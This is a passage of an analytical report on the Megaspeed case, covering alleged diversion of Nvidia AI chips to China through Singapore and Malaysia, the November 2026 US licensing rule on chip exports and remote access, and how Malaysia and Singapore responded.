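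Her company sold Megaspeed on 10 November 2023, and four days later Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner, according to The Business Times' *Everything Nvidia and Jensen Huang have said about Megaspeed* (2026). The buyer was Swiftdata, a Singapore company only a few weeks old. Its owner is James Tan, a Singaporean businessman.

The US licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent took effect on 17 November, a week after the sale. Having a Singaporean owner therefore made it much easier for Megaspeed to buy chips. The requirement had been public since October, so the parties could have had it in mind, but no public evidence shows why they made the sale.

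Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that the company looked at Megaspeed's engineering ability, financing, access to land and power, and customer commitments. The customer was Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. An Alibaba unit signed an agreement to rent computing power in January 2024 and made a payment in June. That month, Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia.

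Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Yet its cash flow statement lists only $844,555 for investing activities in 2024. Either the sellers gave it a lot of credit or somebody else provided most of the money.

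Some of the money came from Alibaba, whose Singapore arm lent to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dubitsky's *Nvidia* (2026). The amount of the loan is unclear. Unlike ByteDance in its deal with Aolani, Alibaba apparently had a claim on the hardware, at least if Speedmatrix failed to repay.

Dubitsky also cites Bloomberg's analysis of customs records, which produced the $4.6 billion figure and put the number of chips at roughly 136,000. That is about $34,000 a chip, a normal price for a server of that period. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that the New York Times gave a similar total of at least $4.8 billion for purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate.

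An earlier New York Times investigation put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in 2024, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025). That would be a little over $2 billion. The larger totals presumably cover a longer period and include the parts that server makers add. By any of these measures, Megaspeed was a large customer for a company that had reported no revenue in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

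### What the investigators did

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of their investigation on 16 November 2026, four days after Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its own. The following sequence comes from these two accounts and Megaspeed's statements.

| Date | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department begins investigating possible export violations | US |
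| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin investigating possible false declarations about server purchases | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS officials carry out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore, and Singapore police interview Alice Huang and take her passport | Singapore, and US in part |
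| After the June check | Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | US |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence against her, warns her and bars her from returning | Singapore |

The two governments describe the June check differently. The American departments call it an "enforcement action" that their agents carried out with Singaporean officers. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed that day. "Voluntary" is probably the better legal description, since American officials have no power to search a company in Singapore.

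If Singapore is right, the two governments investigated the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing that the United States was interested. Singapore particularly needed American help. Its police say the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so investigators couldn't establish the final destination from Singaporean records alone.

Accounts of what happened in Washington also conflict. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). A week later the Commerce and Justice Departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but did not mention the lawyer. Both accounts could be partly true if Commerce stopped its own work and Justice carried on, but without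 the date of the handover it is hard to tell whether there was a gap.

In February 2026, Singapore police decided there was too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the possible false declarations, but they did not clear Megaspeed. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and gave her a stern warning for this instead of seeking charges. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

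That made it harder to question her again. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

### Did Megaspeed's chips go to China?

The most specific evidence comes from Shanghai. In November 2026, Bloomberg found Chinese regulatory filings that described Nvidia Blackwell equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that is among Nvidia's most powerful products.

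This rack was pledged for the $14 million loan to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao. The filing gave the serial number, which Bloomberg traced to the manufacturer, Gigabyte, through a public warranty database, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (2026).

A 72-chip rack costs about $5 million through legal channels and perhaps $25 million on the black market. A bank would not normally lend $14 million against $5 million of hardware, so Shuoyao's bank may have valued the rack at something like the black-market price, although Shuoyao could also have pledged other assets.

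The filings are good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because they don't establish who imported the rack or sent it on. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). But in 2024 Megaspeed gave investors a presentation that illustrated its largest data centre with an image of the Shanghai project. Megaspeed might have planned to put servers there, or somebody might have used the image only because it was convenient.

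Server makers began delivering GB300 racks around the middle of 2025, about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If the rack came through Megaspeed, it probably arrived after the ban. That is possible because Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the ban, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). A "no sell" list stops Nvidia's own sales but doesn't recall servers that manufacturers or resellers already have. Some of the later imports may have been old orders in transit, though $787 million is a large amount for that. Malaysia's permit rule would not have stopped imports into the country.

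One rack also accounts for only 72 of the about 136,000 chips Megaspeed bought. The larger allegation is inferred from chips that seem to be missing from its data centres, and a large share of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate relies on the same inference. According to Senator Cotton's letter, American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. That looks suspicious, but a data centre waiting for power or cooling would also have boxes of unused servers.

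Investigators could test the allegation with electricity records. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips would use about 190 megawatts, nearly half of the 405 megawatts that Malaysia's data centres were drawing in December 2024. The two figures can't be compared directly because Speedmatrix's chips arrived over a longer period, but a load that large would be easy to see in the utility's meter readings. If Speedmatrix's sites were using far less, many of the chips were either switched off or somewhere else.

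Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it said the allegations lacked verifiable evidence, without answering them individually. It also said it took American export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS inspections.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Both statements are about what people at Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if thousands of chips went to China. Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens, telling the committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

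Huang testified that he learned of the American investigation in 2024, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, at least five months later and only after officials had asked for its sales records. Megaspeed was a new company buying billions of dollars of controlled goods, and Nvidia could have paused sales while it checked where they were, although an investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing and a supplier can't drop every customer that comes under suspicion. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia did review where Megaspeed had deployed its chips. Nvidia has declined for more than a year to answer questions about the Shanghai data centre.

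### What Alibaba rented

There is much less doubt that a Chinese company used Megaspeed's chips remotely. Alibaba signed a contract and made a payment, and Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba at YTL's site in Johor. Nvidia knew about Alibaba from the start, since it counted Alibaba's commitment in Megaspeed's favour when vetting the company.

Nvidia replies that the rules at the time allowed such rentals. Megaspeed says only that its business is lawful, which is a reasonable answer to this claim if its ownership was what it seemed to be.

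The rental business also makes the smuggling claim harder to judge. Megaspeed had a real customer that could use large numbers of chips in Malaysia, so its imports alone are not evidence of diversion. But a company could also use a genuine rental contract to justify buying more chips than its customer needed, then sell the rest. To tell which happened, investigators would have to compare the capacity Alibaba rented with the number of chips Speedmatrix imported.

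### Who controlled the company

On paper, Alice Huang gave up her shares and her directorship in November 2023. But the US departments say she was still chief executive when their agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Singapore investigated her as the company's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, which implies that she kept some role for 21 months after she was no longer listed as a director.

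In May 2026, Culper Research quoted an anonymous Megaspeed employee as saying that she was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, so it makes money when a company's share price falls. That motive and the employee's anonymity would make the quote weak evidence by itself, but it is more persuasive alongside the official accounts from two governments.

According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's conclusion that she had understated her role to the police. She might have exaggerated her role to business partners and then minimised it to investigators, but as chief executive and chairperson she was important by any ordinary standard.

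None of this proves that she still owned the company. A chief executive need not hold shares, and James Tan may be the owner, as the records suggest. Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026) reports Megaspeed's claim that its controls follow all laws, including American ones. Megaspeed has not said publicly what Alice Huang did between the sale and her departure.

Who controlled Megaspeed may matter more legally than where the chips went. If its real headquarters or parent was in China, it needed an American licence even for servers that never left Johor. Senator Cotton wrote that its executives were mostly based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. If a court accepted this as evidence of a Chinese headquarters, prosecutors could have a case over nearly all of Megaspeed's purchases without tracing any chips across a border. Alibaba's loan would probably not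 be enough to show that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, because a lender with a claim on a business is not its parent company.

### How the case reached US policy

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 over an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The article also reports that some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese espionage. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and Beijing rejects the allegation. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, and he told the Senate that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

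The scandal turned a two-year-old export investigation into a national political issue. The Commerce Department filed its remote access rule on 16 November, the same day as the joint statement on Megaspeed. Officials had long been working on such a rule, so the scandal may have affected its timing but can't have prompted the work.

A week later the department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The listing is therefore not an official finding that chips went to China.

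It also came 517 days after the check in Singapore. The United States could have listed Megaspeed much earlier on the basis of risk, without waiting for a criminal case. Officials may have wanted to avoid alerting the people they were investigating, but the company had known of their interest since at least June 2025. Over the same period, Washington was pressing Malaysia and Singapore to act faster against diversion.

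Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his country would continue its investigation of Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The US Justice Department is pursuing the criminal case, and Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix shipped chips on.

Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to investigate its business. Nvidia's independent directors are investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Jensen Huang, and a new board committee will oversee export compliance. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but told Nvidia to finish its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick,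 if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

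## The US licensing rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced two licence requirements for AI chips. Suppliers need a licence to send the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the recipient is an American company. Suppliers anywhere in the world also need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. The limit equals about 760 H100s, which would use roughly one of the 1,110 megawatts operating in Johor.

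### Shipments to five countries

The five-country requirement covers AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within each of the five countries. Selat Compute, the invented Johor company, would now need an American licence to sell its 50 old A100 servers to an ordinary Thai buyer or to another Malaysian company in Johor. Malaysia's permit rule does not cover the sale within Johor.

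The reason BIS gives in the rule is that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made that finding, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Other countries face a similar requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries on three US lists, which include China, Vietnam and the Gulf states. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide one, so BIS had to restore them when it formally repealed that rule.

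The effect of the licence requirement depends on how quickly BIS decides applications and how often it approves them. By 5 December the requirement was 16 days old, too new to have a useful record of decisions. A late approval can still be expensive, because operators in Johor must use a minimum amount of the electricity they have reserved.

The five-country requirement does not call for a licence if the chips' final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Stan says these American companies must file monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, that duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, which is sometimes the American company and sometimes its supplier.

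Microsoft and Google can therefore keep equipping their Malaysian sites without a BIS licence. The Singaporean company Aolani and the Malaysian company YTL need a licence for every covered chip, even one that will serve only a Malaysian hospital.

The rule gave shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day grace period. Johnson reports that companies with pending or continuing chip sales have 90 days to get licences, but according to Morrison Foerster's more detailed account, only data centres that were already serving Chinese companies get the 90 days.

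### Computing power for Chinese companies

BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. The new rule keeps much of that position, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It controls the supply of the chips rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the receiving data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

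The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it applies equally to data centres in Norway and Johor. Johnson instead describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary Spring, for example, would count as Chinese because of its parent.

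The requirement also applies when chips stay where they are but are put to a new use. Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider buys 2,000 H100s to serve a local bank and a year later wants to rent them to a Chinese company. That change of use is an in-country transfer, so the provider needs a licence before it switches customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. BIS can therefore control many rentals without classifying them as exports.

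BIS also removed an allowance that suppliers might have used to avoid the licensing requirement. A foreign-made product normally falls outside US export rules if controlled American parts make up no more than a small share of its value, often 25%. Under the new requirement, that allowance doesn't apply to foreign-made systems containing covered chips.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that Malaysia's permit rule also uses. A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. If a chip can process numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The limit applies to the combined TPP of the chips that Chinese companies can access.

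An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 759 of them. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds. Its power figures are about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.1 for each newer chip, including the chip's share of the network and cooling.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the limit | Approximate power |
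|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1.1 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 0.7 MW |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 220 | 0.4 to 0.5 MW |

The limit is about a thousandth of Johor's operating capacity if a site uses H100s, and less if it uses newer chips. Three racks of 72 B300s are enough to reach it. If Nvidia's next chip is twice as fast, a Chinese customer will be able to use half as many without triggering the requirement, unless BIS changes the limit.

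Nearly all the large rentals described in the press exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit, and the roughly 2,000 it used in Norway total six times the limit.

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have exempted shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single buyer, on the grounds that such amounts posed no significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, which is more than the new rule allows, but the older limit applied to a year's shipments, while the new one applies to the computing power available to Chinese companies at any time.

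A customer can still do a lot of computing below the limit, because TPP measures speed and the chips can run all year. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. A customer with 750 H100s could do that much computing in about five months. V3 was among the best free models of its day, but the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. A cluster just below the limit would be useful for research and for running finished models, but it would be too small to compete with the largest laboratories in training new ones.

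That fits BIS's aim, stated in the text Johnson quotes, of making it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, but the new name has no obvious legal effect because the rule identifies the chips by their existing technical classifications.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers from the listed countries combined. Morrison Foerster describes access by "companies" headquartered in those countries, while Wiley describes access by "an entity". If a data centre rented 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, the combined 1,000 chips would exceed the limit, but no single company would be close to it. If BIS counted each company separately, a site could therefore serve dozens of Chinese customers without a licence. Adding them together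 seems the more natural reading of "aggregate", but Morrison Foerster lists the calculation among the points that companies should raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

### Linked sites and recommendation systems

An operator can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. If three linked sites each give Chinese companies 300 H100s, their total is about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the sites aren't linked, BIS counts each one separately, at only about 4.7 million.

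Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This may be ordinary compliance, but it also leaves a way around the limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, because the chips would need to exchange huge amounts of data quickly. But it could run ten separate experiments, or use all 7,000 chips to answer questions from a finished chatbot's users.

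BIS also made an exception for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements people see. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), customers must use the access only for such systems, and reporting requirements apply. Stan says the exception covers systems used by online shops and social media companies.

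The exception clearly benefits ByteDance, whose TikTok service depends on recommendations. Without it, the rule could have disrupted video and shopping apps throughout Southeast Asia, with little gain if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. But a company can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An electricity meter can't show which program is running, so the exception relies heavily on what customers and cloud providers report.

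### Services that were already running

Data centres that were providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The threat may be worded this way because BIS would find it easier to stop the provider from buying more chips than to prove that the continuing service is itself an unlicensed transfer. BIS controls exports, re-exports and transfers, and one of these takes place when a supplier ships a new chip or a provider changes its use. If ByteDance keeps using the same servers for the same work, neither has happened.

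Losing future supplies would seriously threaten Aolani, which plans to take up hundreds of megawatts of new capacity. It would matter less to a provider that already has all the servers it wants, at least until they need replacing.

Chinese customers can still take finished models back to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS removed that control in November.

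### How the rule came about

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and, after the Senate let it lapse, passed a new version in January 2026. The bill would have let BIS control remote access to chips much as it controls exports. In the November rule, BIS instead relied mainly on its powers over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. This probably explains why it tried to prevent the rental of chips indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply them.

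BIS had already covered remote users in a narrower rule, which relaxed controls on H200 sales to China in January 2026. That rule requires licence applicants to list remote end users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Macau and Russia. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions affected only companies applying for such a licence, so a Singaporean firm that could buy chips for Johor without one did not have to list its remote users.

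By about late August 2026, the administration was preparing a broader rule, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the resulting rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, although work on it began more than two months before Jensen Huang resigned.

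The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates security policy, ordered the rule and wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The press release doesn't explain the arrangement. The White House may have wanted a faster or stricter rule than BIS was willing to write. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was also facing questions about its handling of the Megaspeed investigation, so other officials may have wanted control of the subject. In practice, companies will ask BIS what phrases such as "linked data centers" mean, but BIS says it did not write them.

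The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve such "interim final" rules for emergencies, but they are fairly normal for chip controls. BIS used the same procedure for its main restrictions in October 2022 and their revision a year later. Companies may persuade BIS to change the details, but they must comply in the meantime.

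### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claim about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers have a good defence in BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also point to the 90 days, since it would be strange to let such services continue until February if they had always been illegal. BIS could reply that it allowed the time to avoid sudden disruption and never accepted that every earlier deal was lawful.

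BIS might do better to argue about who the end user was. The old opinions concerned the service a provider sells and didn't settle every question about selling servers to that provider. Suppose a small company bought thousands of chips for one Chinese customer, which chose the equipment and lent the money for it. BIS could argue that the customer was the real buyer and that the headquarters requirement had applied since November 2023.

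Such a case would depend on the contracts. Alibaba's loan to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, secured on the whole business, would make this argument easier than an ordinary rental would. Aolani's statement that its customers have no claim over its chips would help its defence. Providers could still face penalties after February, because the US government generally has five years to seek them for an export violation.

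### Why these five countries?

There is good evidence of a diversion risk in some of the five countries. American prosecutors have described shipments through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries imported chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. This does not show that most chips sent to these four countries are at risk, but BIS only needed to find a higher risk than normal.

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because the country doesn't feature in the best-known smuggling cases and is far from the usual routes to China. One possible reason is that TikTok announced plans in 2025 for a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. If so, BIS may be using "diversion" to cover remote use by Chinese companies as well as smuggling. The choice could also reflect unpublished government intelligence or the poor relations between Washington and Brasília.

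The countries left out of the rule are just as important for Malaysia. Aolani plans to install some of its next 22,000 chips in the Philippines, which is not among the five countries covered. A Singaporean cloud provider that can't get a licence for Johor could therefore move its project there, and smugglers could order chips for a Philippine site. The remote access requirement would still apply to services for Chinese companies, so moving would help providers with other customers more.

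### Can BIS enforce the rule?

Remote access is harder to police than smuggling because there is no shipment to inspect. BIS has to learn about it from contracts, company records or people involved in the business. A customer can hide its Chinese parent behind a shell company, and a provider has little reason to investigate closely if the customer pays its bills. The rule makes it riskier for providers not to know who their customers are, but BIS still has to detect violations.

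BIS can probably enforce the rule best through the chip supply. Nvidia and a small number of server makers sell most of the equipment, and their customers want to keep buying. These sellers reportedly refuse to supply any cloud provider with Chinese customers. That goes further than the rule, which allows access below 12,000,000 TPP and has an exception for recommendation systems. Refusing all such providers protects the sellers if BIS later disagrees with their calculations.

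This kind of private enforcement can work quickly, but it is least effective against providers that already own their servers or buy them second-hand. For those providers, BIS would need information from inside the data centre, and in Malaysia it can't enter one without permission.

The five-country requirement should help by creating records. Companies must apply for a licence to send chips to non-American buyers and report the chips that go to American ones. These records should give BIS a fairly complete account of lawful AI chip sales to Malaysia, which the Malaysian government doesn't have. Officials could then visit sites to check whether the chips are still there. The records won't include chips that smugglers declare as something else, and they can't by themselves show who is using a server.

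BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion and, as Stan reports, to make additions to the Entity List. These threats could persuade a host government to cooperate with inspections. But carrying them out would also hurt companies that had obeyed the rule, so BIS may hesitate to do so over a few missing servers.

### American cloud companies and Chinese chipmakers

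The exclusion for American companies gives them an advantage in Malaysia. If Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud provider both offer AI computing to a bank in Kuala Lumpur, Microsoft can order more chips immediately while its competitor waits for a licence. The Malaysian provider may also have to pay more to borrow, because a lender can't be sure that the chips will arrive.

A reasonable security argument for the difference is that American investigators can demand records from Microsoft and prosecute its executives much more easily than they could with a new company in Singapore whose owners are in the Cayman Islands. But American ownership does not rule out diversion. The largest alleged smuggling case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro, although Super Micro was the seller and not the data centre owner. BIS could have reduced the unfairness by offering the same exclusion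 to any provider that accepted American inspections.

The limit on remote access also applies to American cloud companies, including Oracle, which reportedly serves ByteDance from one of DayOne's data centres. The rule favours American providers when they compete for other customers, but it takes the Chinese market away from both them and their foreign competitors.

Chinese chipmakers could gain some of that market, because a company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor has a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones. The money helps those chipmakers improve. Nvidia has long made a similar argument against strict controls. How much the Chinese chipmakers gain depends on how many chips they can make. If their factories are already at full capacity, new orders will raise prices before they increase the supply of computing power, and Chinese AI companies will be worse off in the meantime.

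China's government objected the day after BIS released the rule. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures without specifying any, and that the Foreign Ministry said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. China could extend its ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres to more companies. This would further help Chinese chipmakers, but it would deprive Chinese companies of the better chips that many of them still want.

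The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips of their own design from foreign foundries, which manufacture chips for companies that can't make their own. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer has American approval or the foundry has other accepted evidence. BIS has narrowed the evidence it accepts, depending on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. Stan reports that the tighter checks apply to designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement.

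Malaysia is one of those countries. The change should make it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a design firm in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore, but it will also mean extra work for genuine Malaysian designers. Selangor has been asking data centre investors to buy more from local companies, including chip designers, who may now find it harder to get their most advanced products made.

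## How Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have responded since November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation. Within three weeks, his government had told data centres to stop doing business with it. During those weeks, Malaysia also proposed a law on data centres, began checking past shipments and asked the United States who was importing AI chips. Singapore continued inquiries it had already opened, while officials in Thailand and Indonesia mostly tried to estimate how much the new US rule would cost their countries.

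### What Malaysian ministers said about Speedmatrix

On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave two reasons for not acting against Speedmatrix: there was no "credible evidence" against it, and no foreign authority had made a formal request, Teoh reports.

Johari repeated on 12 November that he had no plans for an investigation. If the company bought chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Strategic Trade Act indeed doesn't restrict chips that stay in Malaysia, but the allegation was that some had left, and checking that would require an investigation.

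His ministry, MITI, was more cautious the next day. It said it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to establish whether companies had lawfully re-exported any chips brought into Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). MITI also described "any verification visits carried out" at Speedmatrix's sites as routine monitoring, leaving it unclear whether officials had made any. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. He added that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but that Malaysia would collaborate.

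On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed that the police had been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025. They wanted to know whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved, The Straits Times reported the next day in *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). MITI is the lead agency, working with the central bank, the tax authority, customs and the communications regulator. Saifuddin said the police had kept MITI informed of their progress.

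These statements are hard to reconcile. Johari may have meant that nobody had opened a separate investigation into Speedmatrix, while the police were looking at diversion in general. But Speedmatrix had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and an inquiry into possible proxy companies should have reached it within 19 months. Either the police inquiry was narrower than Saifuddin made it sound, or Johari left out work his own ministry was leading.

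MITI's statement of 13 November is also hard to reconcile with what Johari had said a day earlier. The ministry was now looking into something its minister had seen no reason to pursue. Both statements could be literally true, because officials can check customs records without opening a formal investigation. Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November may have helped change the ministry's tone.

The remarks about foreign requests are easier to reconcile. The police could have acted on American allegations without a formal request. Singapore did ask Malaysia for information in early 2025, but about the servers in its fraud case, and Anwar was talking about Megaspeed. If he was right, Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed for 21 months, could not establish where its servers ended up, and never formally asked Malaysia, where the servers had gone, for information, though they may have asked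 informally.

### The US rule and the blacklist

On 18 November, Johari said data centre operators should comply with the licensing rule the United States had released two days earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia was also asking American officials to explain the licence requirements and the limits on providing computing services to third parties. MITI would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

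Operators couldn't safely wait for that notice, because the rule took effect on 19 November whether or not anyone had written to MITI. Still, the Malaysian government had good reason to ask questions, since American lawyers were also unsure how to apply parts of the rule.

The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced the review of past shipments on 19 November. Alhadjri and Zain report that Malaysian authorities would carry it out under domestic law, which limits what it can achieve. Before 14 July 2025, AI chips leaving Malaysia needed no permit of their own, so the review could find that thousands of chips went to China in 2024 but that few of the shipments broke Malaysian law. For later shipments, the permit rule would be awkward to apply because it requires that the exporter suspect a link to weapons.

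The United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on 23 November. By 1 December Malaysia had told the operators of the 117 projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do any other business with them. The News International describes this in one place as a request and in another as an order. The difference matters to operators with long contracts, because Speedmatrix could sue for breach of contract if an operator evicted it in response to a request. If MITI issued an order, it is unclear which Malaysian law supports it.

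Malaysia's position has changed considerably since May 2024, when Saifuddin told a US Treasury official that the country recognised only UN sanctions. The government could argue that it is only protecting Malaysian operators, who might lose their chip supplies if they dealt with a blacklisted company. It made a similar argument in July 2025, when it warned companies about secondary sanctions in general terms. This time it named companies to avoid, using names from an American list.

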